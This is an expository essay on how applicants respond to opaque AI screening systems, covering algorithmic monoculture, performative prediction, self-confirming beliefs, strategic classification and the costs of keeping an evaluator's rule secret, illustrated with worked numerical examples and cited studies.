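In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviewed Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who had studied 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play short games, such as popping balloons to measure risk tolerance, and models trained on each firm's current employees recommend candidates. The researchers found 42 models in use across the firms. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, substantially more than independent decisions would produce.

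Suppose the same people apply for four positions, and half are rejected for each one. If the decisions are independent, one applicant in sixteen is rejected for all four, but if a single model with a single cutoff makes every decision, half are. The pymetrics models differ from one another, so the share rejected for all four lies between these figures.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. There, assuming that companies decided independently predicted the rate of total rejection very accurately. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shared vendor is responsible. Experimenters wrote the applications in the earlier study, so those applicants probably differed less in quality than real ones do. When some applicants are much weaker than others, several employers may reject the same people without sharing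 any software. Bana says the newer study has no causal evidence.

A shared vendor also makes rejections misleading. An applicant who believes that four employers judged her separately will take four rejections as strong evidence that she is far from good enough. If the same vendor scored the same games each time, she learns little more from four rejections than from one. She may give up or retrain for another career even though an employer with a different system would have interviewed her. Bana advises people to apply widely, because more applications through the same system won't produce new evaluations. Applicants can partly follow this advice, since they will notice if a second employer asks them to play the same games.

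Changing the features is harder here than in lending. An applicant doesn't know which way of popping balloons a given employer's model favours, and practising the game wouldn't make her better at the job. For some people, contesting the decision may be the only real recourse. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found that many Black and Asian applicants were at a disadvantage. Bana suspects this is because behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. An applicant can't discover this from her own rejections, and the vendor's published audits showed no measurable bias because they averaged the results across positions.

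## Can a false belief about the evaluator become true?

Many employers retrain their screening software from time to time on recent applications. The new rule then depends on what recent applicants did, and they acted on their beliefs about the old rule. If enough applicants act on a false belief, they can change the data and therefore the rule.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer each year and 500 of them are qualified. At first, 10% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones happen to use a certain keyword, so half of the people who use it are qualified, and so are half of those who don't. A model trained on these applications has no basis for rewarding the keyword. Then a false rumour spreads that the employer's software rewards it. Qualified applicants are more likely to hear the rumour, perhaps because they know others in the trade, and 60% of them now use the keyword,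 against 20% of unqualified applicants.

| Stage | Qualified users | Unqualified users | Share of users who are qualified | Share of non-users who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rumour | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| After the rumour | 300 | 100 | 75% | 33% |
| After everyone copies | 450 | 450 | 50% | 50% |

A model retrained after the rumour will favour applicants who use the keyword, so the rumour will have come true. The employer will be right to use the keyword, because accepting people on that basis alone would now be correct for 700 of the 1,000 applicants, up from 500, even though the keyword still makes nobody better at the job.

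Other applicants notice who succeeds, and soon 90% of both qualified and unqualified applicants use the keyword. The employer can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart, but 900 people now spend time on it instead of 100. Until the employer retrains again, anyone who leaves the keyword out is at a disadvantage, including 50 qualified people.

The rumour came true only because qualified people acted on it more often than unqualified people did. If 60% of both groups had used the keyword, it would have stayed uninformative and the rumour false. If 60% of the unqualified and 20% of the qualified had used it, only a quarter of users would have been qualified, and the retrained model would have counted the keyword against people.

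### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Some are self-fulfilling: if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that prevents it.

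The theory's main device is the distribution map. Let $\theta$ stand for the details of a rule, such as its weights and cutoff. $D(\theta)$ is the population, with its features and true outcomes, that results when the evaluator uses that rule. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the rule does on a person $Z$. A rule is performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

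and performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

To find the optimal rule, the evaluator would have to judge every possible rule on the population that rule would produce. A stable rule only has to be the best rule for the population it has already produced, so retraining on that population returns the same rule.

The worked example about résumés and letters shows the difference. The employer wants people who start at 60 or above, and applicants will close a gap of up to 13 points, so the optimal cutoff is 73. But suppose the employer starts with a cutoff of 60 and simply retrains the model, moving the cutoff by whole points, and that 100 applicants start at each score. At 60, 1,300 unqualified applicants end up exactly on the cutoff, along with 100 qualified ones, so retraining raises it to 61. Applicants then aim for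 61, and the cutoff rises again.

The cutoff stops rising at 67 at the latest. By then, 800 qualified and 600 unqualified people score exactly at the cutoff, and raising it would appear to reject more good applicants than bad ones. The employer accepts 600 people it doesn't want and sees no reason in its data to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable rules to echo chambers, because an evaluator using a stable rule never sees data that count against it.

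An optimal rule may do well by changing people instead of learning about them, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on one feature and partly on the prediction itself. Suppose, for illustration, that borrowers with steady jobs would repay 70% of the time, and that a prediction above 50% raises this rate by a fifth of the excess. A bank that predicts 70% finds that 74% repay. It retrains, predicts 74%, and finds that 74.8% repay. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction is exactly right. The optimal rule predicts 83%, and about 77% repay. That prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is lower than at 75%, because the bank has pushed repayment further from 50% and made it easier to predict.

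*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that an evaluator can always make predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule under three conditions.

- The loss is strongly convex, with strength $\gamma$. It curves upwards around its lowest point, so one rule is clearly the best for any given population.
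- The loss is smooth, with constant $\beta$. Small changes in the rule or in a person's data change the slope of the loss only a little.
- The population isn't too sensitive to the rule. Moving the rule by one unit moves the population by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how much of the population has to move and how far.

Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. The stable rule is then close to the optimal one, provided the loss doesn't change too fast with people's data. So an evaluator whose subjects react only mildly loses little by retraining instead of anticipating their reactions.

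If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplest example, the true outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 is retrained on an outcome of 0, so it predicts 0, is retrained on an outcome of 1, and so on forever. This example doesn't meet the conditions because a yes-or-no error jumps at the one-half cutoff instead of changing smoothly.

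### Beliefs in the loop

In this framework, the same rule always produces the same population. This makes sense if people can see the rule, but applicants facing an opaque evaluator respond to a perceived rule $\hat\theta$. In the keyword example, the employer had changed nothing when the rumour arrived, yet the population changed. The evaluator therefore trains its next rule on data that come from people's beliefs:

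$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\hat\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The process can settle only if the rule fits the population that these beliefs produce and people's experience of the rule gives them no reason to change their beliefs. More than one outcome can meet these conditions. If nobody had started the rumour, the keyword would have stayed rare and the model would have kept ignoring it. If the rumour had stopped spreading after the first wave, 75% of users would have remained qualified and the model would have kept rewarding the keyword. In each case, people's belief about the keyword is correct, and the outcome depends on what they believed at the start.

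Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason to expect that false patterns will fade. The theory assumes that an outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that follows the model's own prediction, as when a platform shows a video to more people because it expects them to watch it. If $f^*$ is the independent part, with strength $\alpha$, and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the model's influence, each retraining gives

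$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a penalty that the evaluator chooses, which shrinks all predictions towards zero. Each round multiplies any quirk in the first model by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. If $\beta$ is 2 and there is no penalty, the quirk doubles each round. With a penalty of 4, it shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, and the model ends up ranking videos by $f^*$. A large enough penalty can therefore overcome even a very strong influence from the evaluator, provided that influence affects all videos equally. If some videos respond to predictions more than others, the final ranking can still differ from $f^*$.

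This protects against patterns that the model itself created, but a rumour comes from outside the model. As long as 60% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people use the keyword, 75% of the people who use it are qualified, whatever the model predicts. In Hardt's equation, that pattern would belong to the independent part, and retraining would preserve it. The method can't separate a lasting sign of quality from a habit that persists among qualified people.

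### Why a wrong belief can last

Wrong beliefs can survive in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as a situation in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Her beliefs about what would happen if she acted differently can be wrong, because she never sees it.

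Suppose that, in the last stage of the keyword example, the employer has retrained and no longer rewards the keyword. Half of all applicants now get the job, with or without it. One applicant wrongly believes that leaving it out would cut her chance from 50% to 30%. If the job is worth 250 to her and adding the keyword costs 5, leaving it out seems to lose her 50 on average and save only 5, so she never tests her belief. She can't discover the mistake from her own results, because she is wrong only about her chances without the keyword. She could learn the truth by comparing results with applicants who left it out, but only one in ten did.

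The employer can get stuck in the same way. The example has so far assumed that it learns which of all its applicants were qualified, but employers usually see the work only of people they hire. Suppose that, after the first retraining, it hires only people who use the keyword. Once everyone uses it, the employer finds that half of its hires are unqualified. But its latest information about non-users is from the previous stage, when only a third of them were qualified, so the keyword still looks worth rewarding. The applicants' belief that the keyword counts is then true, even though the employer is mistaken to reward it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a similar gap between the people a model learns from and the wider population. In their worst case, people in the sample respond to the model's predictions in ways that make them true,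 while the wider population responds in ways that make them false.

The applicant and the employer could both correct their mistakes by experimenting. But experimenting doesn't help a person who never considers the true explanation. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, model people who choose among a limited set of explanations, which may all be wrong. In equilibrium, each person does what is best given her belief, and her belief is the explanation $\theta$ that fits her experience best. For a single person who gets no information before acting, the best fit is the one that minimises

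$$\sum_x \sigma(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is how often she takes action $x$, $Q(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of result $y$ after that action, and $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability according to the explanation. Actions she never takes have no weight. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, if people who learn this way settle into a pattern of behaviour, that pattern is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

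One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so her comments make no difference. If she praises everyone above average and criticises everyone below it, the students she criticises will improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises will get worse by the same amount, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. She overlooks this and concludes that criticism improves performance and praise makes it worse, so she starts criticising some above-average performances too. She has seen the results of both praise and criticism many times, and more experience won't correct her.

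People scored by an AI evaluator can easily mistake a chance recovery in their score for the effect of something they changed. A freelancer whose score has just dropped may rewrite her profile, see the score recover, and credit the new wording. If the drop was partly bad luck, the score would probably have recovered anyway.

### Imperfect people make the loop steadier

Standard models of strategic classification leave out this kind of error because they assume that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite evidence from credit scores, restaurant ratings and exams that people don't behave this way. They also cite a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, in which participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. People who saw the app's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but with a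 lot of variation. Those who didn't see them often changed it in the wrong direction.

The assumption of perfect responses also has strange consequences for retraining. In the cutoff example, suppose that 10% of applicants never react, perhaps because they don't know that software is judging them. As before, retraining raises the cutoff from 60, one point at a time. When it reaches 66, the data include a few qualified people below the cutoff who did nothing to reach it. The employer can accept them by lowering the cutoff to 60 without adding errors on its current data, because everyone who reacted and could reach 66 is already there. Next year's applicants then aim for 60, and retraining starts raising the cutoff again.

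Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that rules with a single feature have stable cutoffs if everyone responds perfectly, but none if a randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, never react. Retraining then swings between the cutoff that would be best if nobody reacted and a higher one. A model that seems to settle in theory may therefore not settle with real people.

Assuming that applicants are perfectly informed and perfectly rational also harms qualified applicants. The researchers compared this assumption with many other models of behaviour. In all of them, nobody puts more effort into changing her features than acceptance is worth to her, and anyone accepted under one cutoff would also be accepted under a lower one. Under mild conditions, the best cutoff for perfectly informed, perfectly rational applicants is at least as high as the best cutoff under any of the other models, so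 the social burden on qualified people is also at least as high. An employer that overestimates how well applicants can game its rule will make good applicants do unnecessary work.

If people instead respond with random errors, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model, a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the population. A rule that is at least locally stable (small adjustments can't improve it) then exists even if some people never react, and in simulations the large swings disappear. More noise lowers both the best cutoff and the social burden.

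An evaluator could estimate the amount of noise by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without having to try out harmful rules on real applicants. The survey could also reveal shared errors that the noisy response model leaves out, such as a rumour about a keyword.

People may also copy others without working out a response themselves. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that the more people rely on imitation, the less their behaviour reduces classification accuracy. But in the keyword example, imitation destroyed a useful signal, so its effect probably depends on who copies whom and how quickly.

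### Evidence from real markets

No published study seems to have followed a false belief about an AI evaluator from the rumour, through changed applications, to a retrained rule that makes the belief true. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they simulated how borrowers would react. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describes a test with real outcomes, on a system that warns Wisconsin schools which students may drop out. If the warnings work, they should make their own predictions wrong, because schools will help the students at risk. That effect comes from the schools' response and doesn't involve students' beliefs about the system.

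The best field evidence concerns the last stage of the keyword example, when a useful signal disappears. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after tools like ChatGPT became common. They used a language model to score from 0 to 18 how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before the tools arrived, scoring one standard deviation higher helped an application as much as bidding about $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers typically spent less than two minutes writing an application, so the text itself was weak evidence, but tailoring was a useful signal because workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored applications and were also more likely to complete the job.

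After the tools arrived, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the value of a one-standard-deviation advantage fell to between $11 and $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any useful written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

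This resembles the move from 60% and 20% to 90% and 90%, but the cause was different. Writing a tailored application now took almost no effort, and nobody needed a false belief to take advantage of that. Another difference is that the evaluators were human employers, who could change their minds without retraining a model.

Other studies of cover letters support the idea that weaker applicants catch up. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to Freelancer.com's AI writing tool led to more closely tailored letters and more callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest gains in quality among weaker applicants, but no rise in interview invitations, because the improvements came in standard parts of the letter that matter less to recruiters. In the interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist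 Bo Cowgill argues that when writing takes less effort, applicants can become harder to tell apart or their skill can show more clearly, depending on the conditions. The keyword example is ambiguous in the same way, because the result depends on which group uses the keyword more.

A group could also try to create such a pattern on purpose. In an example from *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a company trains a model to sort résumés by skill, and some of the people whose résumés it trains on agree to add the same keyword. They want the model to learn that anyone who uses the keyword has a particular skill. Unlike the applicants who heard the rumour, they know that the keyword means nothing at first.

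## Does keeping the rule secret stop gaming?

Companies and public bodies that worry about gaming, such as planted keywords and spare credit cards, often keep their criteria secret. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) reports interviews with people who work on machine learning in the public sector. Analysts who modelled tax fraud worried that their model's weights would become less useful if they were public. One head of tax analytics also worried that the agency's own auditors might investigate according to how they thought the model worked instead of what it predicted.

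### The case for secrecy

Keeping the rule secret prevents gaming if people who don't know the rule leave their features unchanged. For example, a school that secretly counts the books in applicants' homes can keep using that count as long as parents don't buy extra books to improve their children's chances.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what an evaluator gives up by making its rule public. In one of their examples, a professor recommends a student for a job. The hiring committee wants to estimate the student's true quality $X$, while the professor wants the estimate to be $X + \Theta$, where $\Theta$ is her bias in the student's favour. Both sides know how the other behaves in general, so she exaggerates by a fraction of $\Theta$ and the committee discounts her letter. It still makes larger errors than it would with honest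 letters, because it doesn't know how biased each professor is. The price of transparency is the ratio of the two errors:

$$\text{PoT} = \frac{\text{error when the rule is public and people exaggerate}}{\text{error when people report honestly}}$$

If the bias varies as much as quality does and is unrelated to it, the paper's formulas give a price of about 1.5 when the committee sorts candidates into two groups and about 3.1 when it sorts them into four. The price is higher with four groups because finer sorting depends more on accurate letters.

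This ratio cannot fall below one, because Akyol and colleagues assume that people report honestly when the algorithm is secret. It therefore measures the loss from strategic behaviour, which equals the loss from disclosure only if secrecy makes people honest. Secrecy doesn't always do so, since the applicants who hide text in their résumés are responding to unpublished rules.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make a better case for secrecy, because the workers in their model do respond to a scheme they can't see in full. A worker has two tasks, and only he knows which is easier for him. If he knows how the employer will reward each task, he can concentrate on the easier one. If he isn't sure which task will pay more and he dislikes risk, he has a reason to work on both. The drawback is the extra risk he bears. Ederer and colleagues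 find conditions in which the opaque scheme beats every transparent one.

Our applicant might likewise divide her weekend between the résumé and the letter, but only if she is unsure which counts for more. If everyone in her field is convinced that the résumé matters most, she will work on the résumé, whether or not they are right.

Secrecy also has some experimental support. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in which standard models predicted 23% worse on average when people knew the rule.

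### How a small mistake about the rule grows

An evaluator that expects people to guess its rule might still prefer to keep it secret. It could choose a rule that accounts for gaming, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, and reveal nothing. The rule would already account for people who guess it well, and those who guess badly would presumably do less harm. Ghalme and colleagues call an evaluator that reasons this way an "optimistic firm" and argue that it is usually mistaken.

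In their model, the firm chooses its rule $f$ on the assumption that people know it. But people see only the features and results of some other people, from which they learn a perceived rule $\hat f$. This does happen outside the model. A crowdsourced project in Germany collected data from the public to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. The price of opacity is the difference between two error rates:

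$$\text{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(f, \hat f)$ is the share of people the firm misjudges when it uses $f$ and they respond to $\hat f$. A price of 0.09 means secrecy makes the firm misjudge nine more people in every hundred.

This loss can be large for the employer with the cutoff of 73. It wants the people who start at 60 or above, so it relies on those between 60 and 72 to raise their scores by up to 13 points. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, with 100 at each whole score from 1 to 100, and they can be wrong only about the cutoff.

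| Believed cutoff | People whose current score the real and believed rules treat differently | People refused because of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 72 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 73 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 74 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 200 | 200 |

When applicants believe the cutoff is 72, their rule and the real one disagree about only the 100 people who start at exactly 72, so the two rules agree on 99% of the original applications. But everyone who starts between 60 and 71 raises their score to exactly 72, and those who start at 72 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The employer rejects all 1,300, although they are all qualified, so the price of opacity is 13 percentage points.

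Ghalme and colleagues call these 1,300 people the enlargement set, meaning everyone whose result depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their guess at it. This set can be much larger than the region where the two rules disagree, because people who game a rule move only as far as its boundary. A rule that accounts for gaming therefore brings many qualified people to the boundary, where a small mistake about the rule can change their result.

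The table also shows that overestimating the cutoff hurts far fewer people than underestimating it. Everyone who thinks the cutoff is a point too low fails, whereas those who think it is a point too high overshoot slightly and get in, except for the 100 who start at 60 and give up.

Everyone in the enlargement set is refused but would have been accepted if she had known the rule, either by making a worthwhile change or by leaving her features as they were. Some of them may be unqualified, though, and refusing them avoids an error, so a large enlargement set doesn't always mean a positive price.

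Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity must be positive if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the group the firm would misjudge if everyone knew the rule. The firm would misjudge some people because even the best possible rule makes errors, and a few more because it learned its rule from a limited sample. In symbols, the condition is $P(E) > 2\,\mathrm{err}(f^*,f^*) + 2\varepsilon_1$, where $E$ is the enlargement set, $f^*$ is the best rule and $\varepsilon_1$ is the extra error from the limited sample.

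This holds because every unqualified person in the set is someone the firm would have wrongly accepted under disclosure, so they can't outnumber its errors. If the set is more than twice as large as the number of errors, most of the people in it must be qualified. A firm that would misjudge 5% of people under disclosure is therefore certain to do worse with secrecy if the enlargement set covers more than 10% of people.

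### Simulated guesses

Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. They drew 5,000 scores from a bell curve centred on zero, counted everyone at or above zero as qualified, and let people raise their scores by up to 2 points. The firm's cutoff should therefore be about 2. Each person the firm judged had seen the scores and results of between 4 and 4,096 others.

The price of opacity was about 0.5 when people had seen very few examples. It levelled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100, even though their guesses were already almost perfect after about 30.

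More information helped so little because of how the population is distributed. Nearly all the qualified people, about 48% of the total, start between 0 and 2. Any of them who sets her target slightly too low will be refused, even if more examples have made her error smaller.

The researchers then used 20,222 loans from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They chose six features that borrowers could change, such as their available credit and how much of their card limit they used. The firm learned a rule from 70% of the loans, using Hardt and colleagues' method. When simulated borrowers knew the rule, its accuracy was close to the 84% that an ordinary model reached on borrowers who changed nothing.

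When the borrowers had to learn the rule from a few examples, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, far more than a real borrower could collect from friends, it was still about 4 points lower. Borrowers with 128 examples often changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. Those with 1,024 mostly changed theirs in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary, like the applicants who aimed for 72.

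Qualified borrowers did worse than these averages suggest. Bad guesses about the rule exclude some qualified people and keep out some unqualified ones, and the price of opacity subtracts the second group from the first. Among qualified borrowers who would have got a loan if they had known the rule, roughly half were refused when they had few examples to learn from. That share fell as the number of examples rose, so secrecy did the most harm to people with few contacts.

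Prosper also had a social network, and Ghalme and colleagues used it to follow five users who learned from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One well-connected user correctly predicted that she would get the loan and changed nothing. Another would have been approved without changing anything, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she made a change she didn't need. A third didn't change enough to be approved, and a fourth, with few contacts, wrongly thought that getting approved would take too much effort.

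The fifth person would also have been approved as she was. She drew such wrong conclusions from her contacts, all but one of whom had been refused, that the changes she made got her refused. This can't happen in the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, where people may misjudge a weight but their changes always raise their scores.

The loans and friendships were real, but the researchers simulated every change that borrowers made. They also counted borrowers as qualified if Prosper had given them a credit grade of B or better, which is a prediction of repayment, rather than checking whether they repaid. The experiment shows how much damage wrong guesses could do if borrowers learned and reacted as the researchers assumed.

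### When secrecy pays

People in these simulations also aim for exactly the cutoff they believe in, leaving no margin in case their guess is slightly off. If the 1,300 applicants who believed in a cutoff of 72 had each aimed one point higher, they would all have got in and the price would have been zero. Real people can also overshoot or undershoot their targets, so the crowd just below the cutoff is probably the worst case. An experiment could measure whether people leave a margin.

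The price of opacity can also be negative. Ghalme and colleagues showed this with a population made of two overlapping bell curves, centred on 0 and 1, where the price stayed well below zero however many examples people had. The employer that leaves its cutoff at 60 is a simpler case, because it gains when gaming fails. If all its applicants think the cutoff is 59, it rejects 1,300 unqualified people who would otherwise have got in, and secrecy improves its accuracy by 13 points.

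The most important assumption is that the firm misjudges what people believe. Ghalme and colleagues also consider a firm that knows exactly how people's guesses depend on its rule. They prove that, with enough data, such a firm can learn a rule close to the best one for those guesses. Suppose our employer knows that applicants always guess one point too low. It can set the cutoff at 60, so that applicants aim for 59. Everyone who starts at 60 or above gets in without any effort, and everyone else fails. A published cutoff of 73 would have been just as accurate, but qualified applicants would have had to work to reach it.

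However, this employer's success depends on applicants staying wrong about the cutoff. If they discover that it is 60, the 1,300 people who start between 47 and 59 will all get in. The employer also has to keep finding out what applicants believe, perhaps through the kind of survey that Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest. An evaluator that publishes its rule has less to find out, though people may still misunderstand the rule. An evaluator can also reveal only part of its rule.

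### Groups that learn different rules

Prosper's borrowers learned different rules because they knew different people. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models how this affects whole groups. In the model, changing their features can improve people's true quality, and the evaluator tries to raise quality as much as possible across the population. It doesn't reveal its weights, so people infer them from the scores of others in their own group.

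A group can learn the weight of a feature only if its members differ in that feature. If none of a woman's friends has ever had a mortgage, she can't learn from their credit scores how a mortgage affects a score. Bechavod and colleagues assume that people are cautious and treat such a feature as if it had no weight. Mathematically, the group's perceived rule is the projection of the true rule onto the features, or combinations of features, that vary within the group.

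In one of the paper's examples, quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third features, and the other about the second and third. If the evaluator scores people with the true weights, the two groups' total improvement is 1.11. Scoring all three features equally raises this to 1.15, because it draws effort towards the only feature both groups understand, even though that feature matters least. If everyone knew the true weights, the total would be 2. Keeping the weights secret therefore loses over 40% of the possible improvement here, even when the evaluator wants people to improve.

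A group can even end up worse than it started. In another of their examples, only the second of two features affects quality. The evaluator gives the first feature a negative weight because one group responds by improving a lot. The other group can learn only about the first feature, so its members reduce it. For them the two features move together, so the second feature also falls and their quality drops. The evaluator accepts this because the first group gains about 13 times as much as the second loses.

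Different information isn't enough to cause such harm. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no group gets worse if all groups find changes equally hard, or if one group finds every change harder by the same factor, such as twice as hard. Nor does any group get worse, however hard it finds changes, if the evaluator uses the most accurate rule and everyone knows that rule. They see this as a reason for a bank to disclose its rule even if it cares mainly about accuracy, since its applicants would become better borrowers.

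Groups can still improve by very different amounts when improving is equally hard for them. The researchers simulated this with data on Taiwanese credit card customers, assuming that people of similar age, education or marital status got their information from each other. The gap in improvement between customers aged 25 or under and older customers was almost seven times the gap between more and less educated customers. The groupings are guesses about who talks to whom, so the simulation is better evidence that such gaps can arise than of where they are largest.

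*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) shows that people with more money do not necessarily cope best with an unclear rule. In its model, people see the rule's weights with random errors, and some take what they see at face value. The errors cancel out on average, so these people's scores rise by as much as if they knew the rule, but they also waste effort on features that hardly count. Those who can change their features more easily make the largest changes and so waste the most effort. In an example with true weights of 1 and 0.5, the group that can change its features more easily loses its whole advantage once the typical error in each weight reaches about 0.67.

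### Secrecy and the effort to improve

Secrecy can also protect features that an evaluator would do better without. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer that uses both a causal feature, such as relevant training, and a proxy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of wearing glasses, which would be a proxy if strong candidates happened to wear them more often.

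Publishing the rule can then help the employer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants want jobs worth 250 each, and 80 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones wear glasses. The employer's secret model hires everyone with glasses. A relevant course would take effort worth 150 from a strong applicant and 300 from a weak one.

If the employer publishes the model, every applicant wears glasses, so the employer can no longer use glasses to choose between them. It has to require the course instead, which every strong applicant takes and no weak one does. Publishing the model leads everyone to game it, but it also improves hiring, because the employer now hires 100 strong, trained people instead of 80 strong and 20 weak untrained ones.

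Disclosing the rule leaves the applicants worse off. Their total gain falls from 25,000 to 10,000 because 100 people have to pay for the course. Even the strong applicants lose on average, because most of them used to get the job just by wearing glasses. Wang and colleagues find that in some conditions disclosure benefits the firm but not the people being judged, although it is often defended as a benefit to them.

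The result depends on how much harder the course is for weak applicants than for strong ones. If it were equally hard for both, nobody would take it, and publishing the rule would destroy the employer's only useful signal. The employer would then do better to keep the rule secret. Wang and colleagues leave out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

The example assumes that nobody thinks of buying glasses when the rule is secret. That is plausible for a feature as odd as glasses, but less plausible for keywords, which applicants already suspect matter. If a rumour about glasses spread, they would lose their value as a signal even without an announcement, and the employer might not find out until its new staff did badly.

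### When the rule keeps changing

The evaluators discussed so far choose their rule once, but many evaluators learn as they go. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* examines whether hiding the current rule helps such an evaluator. People arrive one at a time, and each can change her features, but only to a limited set of alternatives. The evaluator judges her, finds out whether it was right, and may then change its rule.

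People who can't see the current rule $h_t$ respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones:

$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + \gamma h_{t-2} + \gamma^2 h_{t-3} + \dots + \gamma^{t-2} h_1}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-2}}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember. If it is close to 0, they respond only to the latest rule they know about, as students do when they assume this year's admission cutoff will match last year's. If it is close to 1, they give old and recent rules nearly equal weight.

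The researchers compare the most mistakes an evaluator can make in the worst case. With a published rule, this number is roughly $k_{\text{out}} \cdot d$, where $k_{\text{out}}$ is the largest number of alternatives open to any one person and $d$ measures how hard the rule is to learn without gaming. With a hidden rule, the best general guarantee they find is larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{k_{\text{in}}}{1-\gamma}$$

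where $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. They also prove that each part of this factor is unavoidable in some cases.

The $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because people remember decisions made under the old rule. Suppose an employer has long accepted applicants with certificate A, learns that it should accept certificate B instead, and switches without telling anyone. An applicant who could get either one picks A, because A has the better record. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, B's record doesn't overtake A's until the employer has used the new rule seven times, so the employer wrongly refuses the first seven such applicants. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it wrongly refuses 69. If the employer had published the new rule, the next applicant would have chosen B.

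The $k_{\text{in}}$ comes from what the evaluator can learn from its mistakes. People who know the rule and can't pass have no reason to change their features, so the evaluator sees their true ones. If it later finds that it refused a qualified person, it knows which type of person it misjudged. People who are guessing the rule may change their features even when no change can succeed. Suppose applicants of three types could all rewrite their applications to look alike, and only one type is qualified. An employer that refuses such an application and then learns that the applicant was qualified still can't tell which type to accept.

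An evaluator can keep its mistakes to roughly the number of candidate rules by accepting anyone who would pass at least one remaining rule, and dropping a rule each time it accepts someone unqualified. This helps if there are few candidate rules.

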